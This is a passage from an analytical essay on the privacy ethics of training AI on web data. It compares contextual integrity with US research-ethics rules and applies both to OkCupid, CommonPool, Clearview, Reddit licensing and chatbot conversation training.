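A harder version of the objection is that resignation eventually changes people's moral judgements too, as they stop objecting to what they cannot avoid. Rewording the survey questions would not fix that. Researchers could look for signs of it by comparing people who have a real way to refuse with people who don't, or by surveying the same forums every few years. If approval of scraping rose only on sites where members could not refuse, resignation would be a likely explanation.

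Under contextual integrity, people's expectations also aren't enough to determine whether a reuse is acceptable, because norms are legitimate only insofar as they support the purposes and values of their context (*Countering Privacy Nihilism*, 2025). *Data Fusion Challenges Privacy* (2021) questions more generally how much weight policymakers should give to people's expectations. Some caution is sensible, but an assessor who ignored expectations would have to rely on her own predictions about how reuse affects patients, who often know more about that than she does.

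### Countries and communities

*Data Fusion Challenges Privacy* also observes that privacy expectations differ widely across societies. Most of the evidence above comes from Americans and Europeans, whereas a web crawl collects text from around the world. Researchers can measure these differences by presenting the same vignettes to people in several places. Gerdon (2024), in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, did so in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, and *Data Collection and Use as a Matter of Concern* (2023) compared Americans with the Dutch. Contextual integrity is compatible with such variation, because a developer can apply the norms of the place each text came from, using different rules for a Spanish forum and an American one.

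But a country is often too large a unit. In the 2016 Twitter survey, another 100 respondents mainly used protected accounts, which only approved followers can read, and they were consistently less favourable to research. An average for all Twitter users would hide their views. Thyroid patients may hold different norms from other people in their country, and members of a forum for the newly diagnosed may hold different norms from members of one where people have known each other for ten years.

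Surveying every site is impossible. Estimating a percentage to within five points takes about 385 randomly chosen respondents. For the 40.2 million hosts in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl, that would mean about 15 billion responses, far more than there are people, and most sites don't have 385 active members. Researchers would have to survey, for example, a few dozen patient forums and apply the results to other patient forums. They could test whether this is reasonable by checking how closely the surveyed forums agree. If members of nearly all of them reject commercial reuse, a developer can fairly presume that members of an unsurveyed patient forum do too. If the forums differ widely, "patient forum" is too broad a class to have one norm about reuse, and the researchers need to divide it further.

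### Majorities and norms

Even an accurate survey of the right people measures only their opinions, and a majority can dislike a practice without thinking that it breaks a shared rule. For example, most residents of a street may dislike the colour of a neighbour's house and still agree that the neighbour is entitled to choose it. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* adds that the word "norm" is ambiguous, since it can refer to what people commonly do, what they ought to do, or both.

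Some survey answers look like evidence of a norm. In the 2016 Twitter survey, 53% said they would let a university researcher use one of their tweets if asked, and 65% said researchers should not use tweets without permission, so at least 18% gave both answers. These people were willing to let researchers use a tweet of theirs, so they seem to have held a general rule that researchers should ask, even when the answer would be yes.

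Researchers could look for such rules more directly by asking forum members what they think other members would say, and whether they would object if someone copied another member's post to a different site. They could also check whether the forum has a notice that forbids quoting posts elsewhere, whether moderators enforce it, and whether members apologise when they break it. Such notices and behaviour are better evidence of a norm than a survey percentage, but researchers will find them only on sites where the issue has come up.

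The majority in a survey can also be people who bear none of the risk. Many more people may read a patient forum than write on it. If a chatbot repeats a story from the forum, the writer risks exposure, while readers lose nothing and may benefit. In a survey of everyone who visits, readers could outvote writers on whether to protect the writers' posts, so researchers should report the two groups separately. If most readers approved of training and most writers objected, surveying more people would not resolve the disagreement. An assessor would have to decide whose expectations should count for more, and the writers have a strong claim because the forum depends on their posts.

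## What research ethics boards ask about secondary use

Ethics boards have a duty to the people a study is about, and they can reject a project even if most of the public wants to see its results. By that standard, the expectations of the patients who write on the thyroid forum take priority over those of its readers, even though the readers outnumber them. But the rules that boards apply contain a large exception for public data.

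### The Belmont principles

The boards' principles come from the Belmont Report, which a US national commission completed in 1979. A 1974 law had created the commission after a series of scandals. In one of these, the Tuskegee study, researchers watched syphilis progress in poor black men in the rural South and withheld effective treatment to avoid interrupting the study. *Read the Belmont Report*, the official text on the US Department of Health and Human Services website, names three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

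Respect for persons means letting people make their own choices and protecting those who are less able to choose. In most studies it requires informed consent. The commission let researchers withhold some information, but only if the study requires it, any undisclosed risks are minimal, and they have an adequate plan to tell participants afterwards where appropriate. It also asked reviewers to distinguish studies that disclosure would ruin from those where it would "simply inconvenience the investigator". Scraping a patient forum without telling anyone is hard to excuse on that basis, because notifying members would not ruin the training, though it might leave the developer with fewer posts.

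Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. The commission considered effects on subjects, their families and society, and gave special weight to effects on the subjects. Benefits to other people can sometimes be enough on their own to justify a risk, as long as the researchers protect the subjects' rights.

Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. In the 19th century, poor patients on hospital wards served as research subjects while private patients received most of the improved care. The commission wanted reviewers to check whether researchers had chosen a group "simply because of their easy availability". Web scrapers choose their sources largely by availability. A crawler copies a patient forum because the forum requires no login, but misses a richer patient who describes the same symptoms to a private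 specialist. The burden on each forum member is tiny compared with what the men in the Tuskegee syphilis study suffered, and members can use the resulting chatbots, so scraping the forum is far from the injustice the commission had in mind. But the forum's availability is still a reason to ask whether a developer needs the patients' posts or just finds them easy to get.

### When a board has to approve a study

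The Common Rule turns these principles into regulation. Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted the HHS text in 1991, and it stayed virtually unchanged until a major revision in 2017. Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) says the revision was meant to better protect subjects and reduce "burden, delay, and ambiguity for investigators". The current text is in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's online edition. As of June 4, 2026, it listed no amendment to the rule after June 2018.

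Suppose a scientist wants to reuse existing data and will never contact the people it describes. She needs a board's ordinary approval only if all of the following hold:

covered ∧ research ∧ living person ∧ identifiable ∧ private ∧ ¬exempt

The sign ¬ means "not". If any one of the six conditions fails, she can go ahead without that approval.

Research is *covered* if a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates it. That includes a university linguist's work under a federal grant, but generally not work that an AI company funds itself.

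*Research* is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", which the Belmont commission explained as theories, principles and statements of relationships. Training a commercial chatbot produces a product, and the model's ability to generalise to new questions does not make it knowledge in this sense. If the company's scientists also publish a paper on how memorisation grows with model size, that part looks like research. The commission thought any activity with an element of research should undergo review. The rule excludes journalism and biography that focus on particular people, so the reporter who scrapes the surgeons' forum would not need a board's permission.

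The *living person* is the one the information is about, so the thyroid patient's sister counts as much as the patient. The rule also applies when an investigator "generates" identifiable private information. A scientist who used a model to work out the teacher's name would therefore have a human subject, even if no web page connected the name to the post. Inferences are hard to analyze under Nissenbaum's theory because they have no sender, but the Common Rule does not require a sender.

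Information is *identifiable* if the investigator knows or "may readily" ascertain whose it is. In 2016, a determined stranger might have needed several evenings to find the teacher from her town, her job and her sister's illness. A chatbot might now do it in a minute, so a post can become identifiable even if its text stays the same. Federal agencies are supposed to re-examine what the term means at least every four years, with advice from experts on re-identification.

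Information is *private* if it is about behaviour in a setting where a person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording, or if someone provided it "for specific purposes" and can reasonably expect it not to become public, such as a medical record. This definition is close to contextual integrity, since it depends on the setting, the purpose and what people expect. The woman's own diagnosis probably isn't private under this definition, because she put it on an open page, but her sister's probably is, because the sister disclosed it within the family and could reasonably expect it to stay there.

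The Common Rule's exemption for public data removes that protection from the kind of data that web crawlers collect. Secondary research on identifiable private information is exempt if the information is "publicly available", regardless of why the person shared it, what she expected or who made it available. The sister's diagnosis is private under the definition, but a scientist may use it without consent because somebody else posted it publicly. The rule doesn't define "publicly available", so the exemption could also cover therapy notes that hackers stole and posted online, though a sensible board would refuse to call those publicly available.

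A second exemption applies if the investigator records the information so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, and does not contact or re-identify them. A developer who masked e-mail addresses but kept the teacher's town, job and drug would not clearly qualify. The ban on contact and re-identification also binds only the investigator, not whoever gets the data later. In 2006 the internet company AOL released over 20 million search queries from 658,000 users to help academics. Other people then identified some of the users from their searches (Zimmer, 2018).

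Researchers can also rely on broad consent, under which people agree in advance to future studies of a described kind. The description must be detailed enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow, and a board does a limited review to check that each study fits the consent given. If someone refuses broad consent, a board may not later waive consent for storing or reusing that person's identifiable data.

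### Waiving consent

A study that qualifies for no exemption needs the subjects' consent or a waiver. To waive consent altogether, a board must find that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations;
2. the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
3. they could not practicably do it with data stripped of identifiers;
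4. the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
5. the subjects will receive further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Suppose a federally funded university team wants to train a model on a patient forum that requires a login, and its board decides that the posts are private, identifiable and not publicly available. To waive consent, the board must find that the research would be impracticable without the waiver, which the team could easily show if it needs posts by thousands of people who used old pseudonyms. The requirement to use identifiable data only when necessary is more demanding. The team would have to remove usernames and towns first, because a model can learn about a drug's effects without them. Whether the research poses only minimal risk is debatable, because the chance that the model memorises a post is small, but the harm to a teacher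 whose pupils' parents read it could be serious.

Posts that anyone may study without review could therefore require five separate findings once a forum adds a login page. Developers could also use the five conditions as a checklist for open forums, since none of them depends on a login.

Even in a full review, the board weighs risks to subjects against the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge, but should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". It could therefore consider whether a model might expose a forum member, but probably not whether insurers might later use the findings to identify people with the disorder. The Belmont commission had recognized that research can also affect families and society.

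HHS may soon loosen the rule. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* says the department is considering a revision that would widen exemptions for certain low-risk research. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* from APLU, an association of American public universities, lists a rule on exemptions and IRB oversight at the proposal stage. The proposal was still unpublished on September 20, 2026, according to *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026).

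### The OkCupid release

Emil Kirkegaard, then a graduate student at Aarhus University, led the Danish researchers who released the OkCupid data. He set up a profile on the site to gain access and ran a scraper from November 2014 to March 2015. It collected usernames, ages, locations, sexual orientations and answers to the 2,600 most popular multiple-choice questions, such as whether users had been unfaithful to a spouse. In May 2016 he and Julius Bjerrekær posted the nearly 70,000 profiles on the Open Science Framework, a website where scientists share data. In a draft paper submitted to a journal Kirkegaard ran, they argued that releasing the data "merely presents it in a more useful form". They kept the usernames so that other researchers could collect details the scraper had missed, such as height and photographs. Zimmer found no sign that Kirkegaard had sought consent from OkCupid or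 its users, or approval from any ethics body.

Much of the data was not public in the ordinary sense. Fortune (2016) reported that anyone could find users' photographs and basic details through Google, but that only logged-in members who had answered the same questions could see a user's answers. To find out whether a stranger took drugs, a member first had to say whether he did. People who downloaded the dataset could see the answers without revealing anything about themselves. Kirkegaard told Fortune that he and Bjerrekær had considered it "an obvious case of public data scraping". *FAQ about the OKCupid dataset* (Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær, 2016) denies any hacking but concedes that whether the data is public "depends on the definition used". That is correct, so calling the data public could not justify releasing it.

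Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016) reports that the Open Science Framework removed the dataset because OkCupid filed a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. OkCupid also complained of a breach of its terms of service, according to Global News, whose reporters could still download a copy from another site. The company was defending its own rights, and the users had no part in the dispute.

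Zimmer, who studies the ethics of internet research, analysed the release with a nine-step version of contextual integrity. The first six steps are used to establish whether the practice departs from a norm, the next two to evaluate the departure, and the last to reach a verdict. Zimmer concludes that the release broke the dating site's norms, brought its users no direct or indirect benefit, and undermined their purpose in using it.

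The release also fails the Common Rule's requirement that researchers minimise risk. Global News reports that the paper was an attempt to measure users' cognitive ability, and the researchers could have tried that without publishing usernames. A scientist could argue that research is meant to benefit everyone, not just the dating site's users, and the Common Rule does count the importance of the knowledge a study may produce. But researchers must minimise risk even if the knowledge is important. It is harder to say whether collecting the data and keeping it private would have been wrong.

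Zimmer considers "it was already public" too crude a rule for reusing data, but he thinks a ban on quoting any tweet would be just as crude. He points out that such a ban would be paternalistic, because it would ignore people who had carefully written something for the public and might want credit for it.

An American board might not have stopped the release either. The Common Rule did not apply to a privately run Danish project, and Engadget's *Publicly released OkCupid profiles taken down due to DMCA claim* (2016) reports that Aarhus University said the project was not part of Kirkegaard's student work. If a federally funded American team had done the same thing, the outcome would have depended on whether answers that any member could unlock were "publicly available". Boards might disagree about that, because anyone could open an account but members had to answer first.

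In *OkCupid and the Ethics of Big Data Research*, written for PRIMR, an association of research-ethics professionals, Zimmer explains that researchers often treat posts as public if users haven't visibly restricted them. He mentions a team that downloaded the Facebook profiles of 1,700 college students and compared its work to "sitting in a public square" and taking notes. Like the defence of street cameras, this comparison leaves out reciprocity, since users of a social network can't see who is collecting their posts. Zimmer adds that the site's confusing settings and changing terms make it hard to tell what users meant to allow.

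### Harm to a group

Reuse can also harm a group without exposing any of its members. The Havasupai are a small Native American tribe in and around the Grand Canyon. From 1990, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from members to look for a genetic cause of diabetes, which was very common in the tribe. The consent form described a broader study of "behavioral/medical disorders", but tribe members said they had thought the project was about diabetes.

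Scientists later used the samples in work on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The Havasupai found the first two subjects stigmatising. The migration research conflicted with their account that their people began in the canyon, because it supported the theory that their ancestors had come from Asia. Carletta Tilousi, a tribe member, found out about these studies in 2003 at a student's presentation of doctoral research at the university. The tribe and some of its members sued. In 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 of them $700,000 in total and to return the remaining blood, so no court ever decided whether the consent form had covered the later studies.

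Removing the names would not have prevented this harm. A paper on inbreeding among the Havasupai affects all of them, including those who gave no blood. Yet under the current Common Rule, a scientist who cannot readily identify the donors of the blood samples she receives is not studying human subjects, so she needs neither consent nor a board's approval. Since the 2017 revision, consent forms for studies that collect identifiable samples must say whether researchers might remove the names and reuse the samples without asking again. A Havasupai donor given that notice could have refused to take part, but could not have agreed to diabetes research while ruling out schizophrenia research.

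Reusing the thyroid forum's posts is less of a betrayal, because its members have no agreement with the AI developer, whereas the Havasupai gave blood to particular people who had told them what it was for. But reuse can still harm the group. If a model learns from a few hundred posts that people with this disorder are moody and unreliable, it may give worse advice about any employee who has it, including one who never posted, and masking names in the training data would not prevent that.

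### How data science escapes review

Metcalf and Crawford (2016) argue that data science escapes rules designed mainly for medicine. Those rules separate research from ordinary practice, but technology companies run experiments on their users as part of their business. In a 2014 study, Facebook changed the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds to see how it affected their mood. Cornell University's ethics board decided that it had nothing to review, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell academics who helped to analyse the results had seen only those results. Facebook itself was not obliged to consult a board.

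Metcalf and Crawford's other main objection is to the exemption for public data, which would make sense if disclosure were the only danger in using data. They point out that people can also combine public data with other datasets and so put individuals and communities at serious risk. In 2016, for example, British researchers used only public data to strengthen the case that a man named by a newspaper was the anonymous street artist Banksy. They compared the locations of Banksy's artworks with addresses linked to the man.

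This is a good objection to exempting all public data, but it doesn't show that boards should review every use of it. Thousands of harmless projects also combine public datasets, such as bus timetables and weather reports. Metcalf and Crawford want a new theory of what it means to be a data subject, which would take years to turn into something a board could apply.

Boards also disagree with one another. Lee Green and colleagues reported in 2006 that they had sought permission to run the same observational study at 43 primary care clinics for American veterans. Thirty-one sites required a full review, ten allowed a quicker one, one exempted the study although it did not qualify, and one rejected it as too risky. These figures don't measure disagreement about online data, but the boards were reviewing a familiar kind of medical research, and there is little reason to expect more agreement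 about scraped posts. Zimmer reports considerable disagreement among researchers about what counts as public, whether "found data" requires consent, and when computational work becomes research on human subjects.

Since 2020, most American institutions working together on a covered study have had to rely on a single ethics board. This prevents conflicting decisions about that study, but different boards can still reach opposite decisions about nearly identical studies.

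### What developers could borrow

Commercial developers could not simply adopt the IRB system. The law does not require most of them to submit to review, and a company that does so voluntarily can stop when a review becomes inconvenient. Timing is another problem, because the Common Rule requires a board to approve federally supported research before it begins, whereas developers train on archives that crawlers filled years ago for no particular purpose.

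Research ethics boards can review plans for very large datasets because they don't inspect individual records. A board could review a plan to train on ten million patient forum posts in an afternoon. But because it would be judging only a description of the data, it would not notice the one forum where members post photographs of their children. For the board to catch such cases, a developer would have to give it samples from each class of site, including the strangest ones its software could find.

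IRBs are less independent than outsiders may assume. A board needs at least five members, but only one must come from outside the institution. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. At an AI company, nearly every employee with shares would have an interest in the next model. A company could fill most seats with outsiders, but it would still choose them and probably pay them.

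Another Common Rule provision would be more valuable to copy. An institution's officials may reject a study that the board has approved, but may not approve one that it has rejected. Under the same rule, a developer's chief executive who wanted the thyroid posts could not overrule a refusal. Boards must also keep minutes that record their votes, their reasons for rejecting research or requiring changes, and a summary of disputed issues. They can suspend a project that causes unexpected serious harm. A developer could adopt all these practices without becoming subject to the Common Rule, and regulators could later read the minutes.

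Developers could also ask some people fewer consent questions. Hutton and Henderson (2020), in *I Didn't Sign Up for This!*, tested whether social norms could reduce the number of questions researchers ask social network users. If a person's first few answers matched what most people were willing to share, the system stopped asking and used the norm to predict the rest. This saved time without losing accuracy for the roughly 28% of 109 participants who conformed to the norms, but the researchers had to keep asking everyone else. A forum's owner could use a similar method to ask members about training, though it would not help with people who left the site years ago.

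### The case against more boards

Critics argue that IRBs already delay useful work and that extending them to AI would do more harm. Green and colleagues' staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on ethics approvals for a single observational study. In 2007, staff in Michigan hospitals were using a short checklist to prevent infections from catheters, and infections had fallen sharply. A board at Johns Hopkins University had found the project exempt, but the federal office that supervises IRBs disagreed, and the researchers stopped collecting data until the office relented early the next year. Patients could have died from infections because of the delay.

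Delaying AI developers would do harm too. If a model helps patients recognise a dangerous side effect, holding it back for six months harms people the board will never meet. Boards also have an incentive to be too cautious, because the public blames them for approving a study that causes a scandal but seldom for blocking a useful one. And asking everyone for consent changes whose writing ends up in the data.

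The benefits are much harder to measure. Nobody can count the harms that boards have prevented, and abuses like Tuskegee might have become rarer anyway as doctors' attitudes changed and lawsuits became more common. Researchers may drop their worst ideas because they know a board will read the proposal, and those ideas would not appear in any record of rejected studies. A lack of good measurements is not evidence that the benefits are small, so the law professor Carl Schneider goes further than the evidence warrants when he concludes that the system does more harm than good.

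The critics have a stronger case against reviewing all training data than against reviewing only a few sensitive classes. A developer doesn't need a committee to approve an encyclopaedia. A committee could review patient forums, bereavement groups and sites used mainly by children in a few weeks while engineers prepared the rest of the data, so the review need not delay the model. The developer could also check whether the review helped by testing whether models trained under the committee's conditions revealed less about the people who wrote the posts.

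## Both tests applied to five kinds of training data

Many kinds of data fall between encyclopaedias, which a committee might approve, and patient forums, which it might not. Five cases cover much of the range: Wikipedia text, Reddit posts sold under licence, a scraped image collection called CommonPool, the faces in Clearview AI's search engine, and people's conversations with chatbots. The verdicts here come from applying the two procedures, except where a named author or a real ethics board reached them. Neither Nissenbaum nor any board has endorsed the verdicts that come from applying the procedures here.

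The Common Rule would not cover most of these projects, since they are commercial. This section therefore applies it as if a federally funded university team had done the same thing as part of a study of how models learn. The Congressional Research Service suggests that policymakers consider whether the rule should apply to secondary research that develops AI, and whether its protections are strong enough if it does.

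### Wikipedia text

Wikipedia's editors write for anyone to read. They publish under a Creative Commons licence that lets people copy and adapt the text for any purpose, including a commercial one, if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. The editors have therefore accepted in advance that developers may receive the article about volcanoes and train on it. The article also isn't about a person, so training on it is not a prima facie violation of contextual integrity. An ethics board would have nothing to review either, because the article contains no private information about a living individual.

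Biographies of living people need more care, since the person described did not write the article and may dislike it. Wikipedia's rules require editors to remove contentious claims about living people that lack a good source. A crawler can accidentally defeat that norm by copying a false accusation minutes before an editor deletes it. A developer could largely avoid this by comparing two copies of the article taken a few weeks apart and training only on text that appears in both. The Common Rule would not require this comparison, because the accusation was public when the crawler copied it.

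Editors may have a different complaint, that a chatbot doesn't credit them when it explains volcanoes. That concerns authorship, so it falls under Mussgnug's wider version of the theory or under copyright. If chatbots also draw away readers who would have become editors, training could eventually damage the encyclopaedia it depends on. That damage would count against training in the third layer of Nissenbaum's evaluation if the text were personal.

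### Reddit posts sold under licence

Reddit posts are about as easy to access as Wikipedia articles, but people write many of them for other members of a community. In a divorce community, a father might describe his custody dispute and get advice from strangers who have been through one. When Reddit licenses the posts to an AI developer, Reddit becomes the sender, the developer becomes the recipient, and a sale replaces the exchange of advice. The father may never learn of the licence. King, Klyman and colleagues found in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that Google's privacy policies did not mention its licence for Reddit data, although the press had reported the licence.

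A licence resolves Reddit's objections to scraping, because Reddit gets paid and can set conditions. It does little for the father. Reddit's terms allow the company to sell his post, but they don't establish that members of a divorce group expect it to. The payment also goes to Reddit rather than to the people who disclosed personal information, although some of it helps keep the site free for him to use.

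The result depends on the community. A thread comparing laptops contains little personal information, and its authors wrote for strangers who want to buy one, so training on it breaks no obvious norm. Training on the divorce group's posts is a prima facie violation, for much the same reasons as training on the thyroid forum's. A developer could make the licence as a whole much easier to justify by excluding deleted posts and communities where people discuss their own health, families or crimes.

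A board would probably exempt all of it, the divorce group included, because anyone can read the posts.

### CommonPool

CommonPool is a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. Its makers collected the image addresses and captions from Common Crawl's archives for 2014 to 2022 and released the dataset in 2023. They distribute the addresses and captions, and each user runs a script that downloads the images again. The makers say they intended it for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use. CommonPool overlaps heavily with LAION-5B, an earlier dataset used in training the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

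Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited a random 0.1% of CommonPool, or 12.8 million items. Software flagged captions and text within images that looked personal. The researchers then checked flagged items by eye, because the software often mistook random digits for identity numbers. They found passports, driving licences, and credit cards with names and security codes. They also found a picture of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition.

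To estimate the number of résumés, they searched for terms such as "curriculum vitae" and inspected the 3,634 matching images that still loaded. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not an obvious fake. The researchers matched 168 of them to a real person's online profile or press coverage, requiring at least three shared details, such as city and graduation year. The sample is a thousandth of the dataset, so the estimate for the whole is

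168 × 1,000 = 168,000

with a 95% confidence interval from 136,000 to 200,000. Hong and colleagues report the lower end, and even that leaves out people with no public profile to match.

They also tested CommonPool's main privacy measure, software that finds faces and blurs them by default. In 100,000 random images, a second face detector flagged 1,445 in which the first had found nothing. The researchers confirmed human faces in 854 of these. Scaled up, that gives

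(854 / 100,000) × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million

images in which the blurring misses every face, with an interval from 100 to 119 million. Most of the missed faces are small and would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13.

A job seeker sends her résumé to people who might hire her, or posts it where recruiters will see it. Some of the résumés in the audit also gave referees' phone numbers or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Anyone who downloads CommonPool gets all this and can use it for any purpose, which is a clear prima facie violation of contextual integrity. Hong and colleagues go further and argue that indiscriminate scraping cannot respect contextual integrity at all, because images spread from site to site until nobody can trace where they came from. In one case, a military document showing someone's Social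 Security number was apparently first posted on that person's own social media account, but it entered CommonPool from an unrelated image host. This is a good argument that people who scrape indiscriminately cannot show that they have followed the norms, but not that every item breaks one, since CommonPool also contains many pictures of toys and other products.

The best defence of CommonPool is that it is open. Outsiders could not have run this audit on a company's secret collection, which may contain just as many passports. But a dataset can be open without including identifiable people. CommonPool's makers trained models with and without blurred faces and got similar results, so a much stricter filter would probably preserve most of the scientific value.

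In this case a university board did make a ruling, though on the audit of CommonPool and not on the dataset itself. It decided that the study by Hong and colleagues did not involve human subjects because the data came from the web, even though the study included looking up the people named in the résumés. A board that reached that decision would probably also find no human subjects in the building of CommonPool. As a precaution, the researchers still stored the images on a secure server and changed details in their published examples. They urge boards to re-examine how they exempt scraped data.

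### Faces scraped by Clearview AI

Clearview uses its photographs more as a search index than as a training set, but both tests can be applied to this notorious reuse of public images. A woman might post a wedding photograph for her friends to see. Clearview copies it, computes a numerical template of each face, and lets a client upload a picture of a stranger and find the wedding photograph. According to David Golumbia's essay in Real Life's *Fair Game*, the company took images from employment, news and educational sites and from Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, Instagram and the payment app Venmo. Representatives of those companies told the *New York Times* that their policies prohibited such scraping.

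Almost every parameter has changed. The recipients are now police officers and other clients instead of friends, and the photographs are secretly copied for sale instead of shared. The information is different too, because a picture of guests at a party can now be used to identify each of them in the street. This is a prima facie violation on any plausible account of what people expect when they post family photographs.

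Clearview could point to the crimes its clients solve, a serious benefit that contextual integrity can take into account. But the norms of police work usually require some suspicion before officers search through a person's life, and Clearview's searches cover everyone in its database, whether or not they are suspected of anything. Searches for a named crime under a judge's order might be defensible, but sales to shops and landlords would not be. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview, partly under an Illinois law that requires consent for face templates, and the settlement made a similar distinction. According to the ACLU, it permanently bars Clearview from offering the database to most businesses and other private entities across the United States. A lawyer for Clearview said the settlement required no material change to the business.

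Golumbia argues that scraping in general disregards contextual integrity, since people who publish a tweet have not agreed to publish everything an analyst can infer from it. That claim is too broad, as some of his own examples show. The *New York Times*, for example, scrapes election results from local government sites, and no voter or official expects the results to stay on those sites. Golumbia is more careful when he doubts that anyone yet knows enough about scraping to say whether it is abusive in general.

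Clearview's chief executive has defended the company by saying that it collects "only public data from the open internet". That defence nearly works under the Common Rule, which has an exemption for public data. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) also excludes from "research" any analysis done for a criminal justice agency and authorised by law solely for criminal investigations, so many police searches would never go to a review board.

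A board's one good argument for reviewing the university team's version of Clearview is that the rule also applies to private information investigators generate, and nobody made the face templates public. If the exemption covers only the photographs, the team needs consent or a waiver for the templates. It would be very unlikely to get a waiver, because letting any stranger with a camera identify people puts them at more than minimal risk.

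### Conversations with chatbots

Chatbot companies already have their users' conversations, so they don't need to scrape them. King and colleagues analysed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They conclude that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is thinner for Amazon. Its written policies don't mention the practice, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in the chat window about improving "our services, including AI models". Anthropic used to ask users first, but switched to an opt-out in September 2025.

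People can reveal more to a chatbot than to a search engine. King and colleagues give the example of a user who, seeking advice, discloses that he has HIV and that he got it from injecting drugs. If the company then trains on the conversation, it uses the data for a new purpose, even though the data stays where it was. The conversation may also reach new recipients. Google and OpenAI warn that human reviewers may read chats, and contractors working for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying details. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not, while Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely.

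Chatbots are too new for their users to have settled norms, but the companies typically leave business customers' conversations out of training unless the customer opts in. Businesses mostly want to protect trade secrets, while the man with HIV wants to protect his reputation, but both tell a hired assistant something to get help. It seems fair to presume that he expects similar discretion. If so, training on his conversation without his clear agreement is a prima facie violation, unlike training on a request to convert cups into grams.

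The companies have a better justification here than they have for scraping, because the people who supply the data also use the product. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues regard as a way to make users feel guilty about refusing. The label may still be accurate, and asking users openly would show how many of them agree to share their data in return for a better model. The justification is weaker for teenagers, who cannot legally consent. Google trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in, and Microsoft excludes users it knows to be under 18. Meta's and OpenAI's policies don't address the question, and King and colleagues infer that both companies probably include teenagers' chats by default.

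This is the one case where a board might well be the stricter judge. The chats are not publicly available, so the exemption for public data does not apply. A person also becomes a human subject when an investigator obtains information by interacting with her, and HHS defines interaction to include communication. If a chatbot is the research team's instrument, as an online questionnaire would be, its users are subjects. Under HHS guidance (2018), they remain subjects even if the team later replaces their names with codes.

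The team would then need informed consent, which has to begin with a short, focused account of the key facts. OpenAI's users had to look through at least six documents to learn what happened to their chats. A waiver would be hard to get. The team would have to show that the research is impracticable without one, but it could ask each user for consent the next time they log in.

### The verdicts side by side

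The last column assumes that a covered university team carried out the reuse as research.

| Case | What changed | Prima facie violation? | What could justify it | An ethics board's likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | A new kind of reader, whom the licence allows | No, apart from claims about living people that editors have removed | Little to justify | No human subjects |
| Licensed Reddit posts | The host sells what members told one another | Yes for support groups, no for most product and hobby threads | Leaving out sensitive communities and deleted posts | Exempt, because the posts are public |
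| CommonPool | Images meant for employers, readers or relatives go to anyone, for any purpose | Yes for the personal material; Hong and colleagues extend this to indiscriminate scraping as such | Open research, after much stricter filtering | No human subjects, as a real board decided about the audit |
| Clearview AI | Family pictures become a way to identify strangers | Yes | Perhaps police searches under a judge's order | Exempt, unless face templates count as new private information |
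| Chatbot conversations | A request for help becomes training material | Yes for sensitive chats without clear agreement | Asking first, since users share the benefit | Consent needed, unless a separate team receives the chats without identifiers |

### Why the tests disagree

The tests disagree most sharply about Clearview. An ethics board asks early on whether the data is public, and if it is, the board never weighs the harm. Even a full review would leave out long-range effects, which might include how police later use a better face search. An assessor using contextual integrity considers the police from the start, because they are the recipients.

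The exemption is useful because without it, a historian who reads old newspapers or a student who counts the adjectives in restaurant reviews might have to wait weeks for a committee's decision. Both projects would also pass the contextual integrity test, but only after somebody had worked out the norms of newspapers and restaurant reviews. The exemption avoids that work because it rests on the assumption that public data is harmless to reuse, which is true of the reviews but not of the wedding photograph.

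Names are the other main source of disagreement between the two tests. The research office at UMBC, a Maryland university, explains in *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information* that a project can qualify for exemption if investigators start with identifiable data and extract what they need in a form that nobody can connect to the subjects. If a university team gets a million chatbot conversations in that form, the board is satisfied and the team doesn't need consent, although it would have needed consent for the same sentences if it had run the chatbot itself. The users' purpose in writing is still the same, and nobody has asked them about the new use.

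A defender of the board could reply that contextual integrity should be satisfied too, because it is a theory of personal information, and there may be none left to protect if nobody can connect a conversation to a person. That is right if the anonymity is perfect. The user might still resent helping to build a product, but that would not be a complaint about privacy.

Removing names seldom makes data perfectly anonymous, however, and the Common Rule treats data as identifiable only if the investigator can readily identify the subject. The Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators doubt that this definition is adequate now that AI makes re-identification easier. UMBC also tells researchers to seek advice if merging several public datasets might make participants easier to identify. By that standard, every developer should seek advice, because a training corpus merges millions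 of sources.

The two tests agree more on what the remedy should be than on whether one is needed. To justify CommonPool under contextual integrity, its makers would have to filter out the résumés and faces. A board considering a waiver of consent would probably ask for the same, since the makers' experiment suggests that the research can be done without identifiable faces. For chatbots, both tests point towards asking users before training on sensitive conversations.

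### Judgements that careful assessors could dispute

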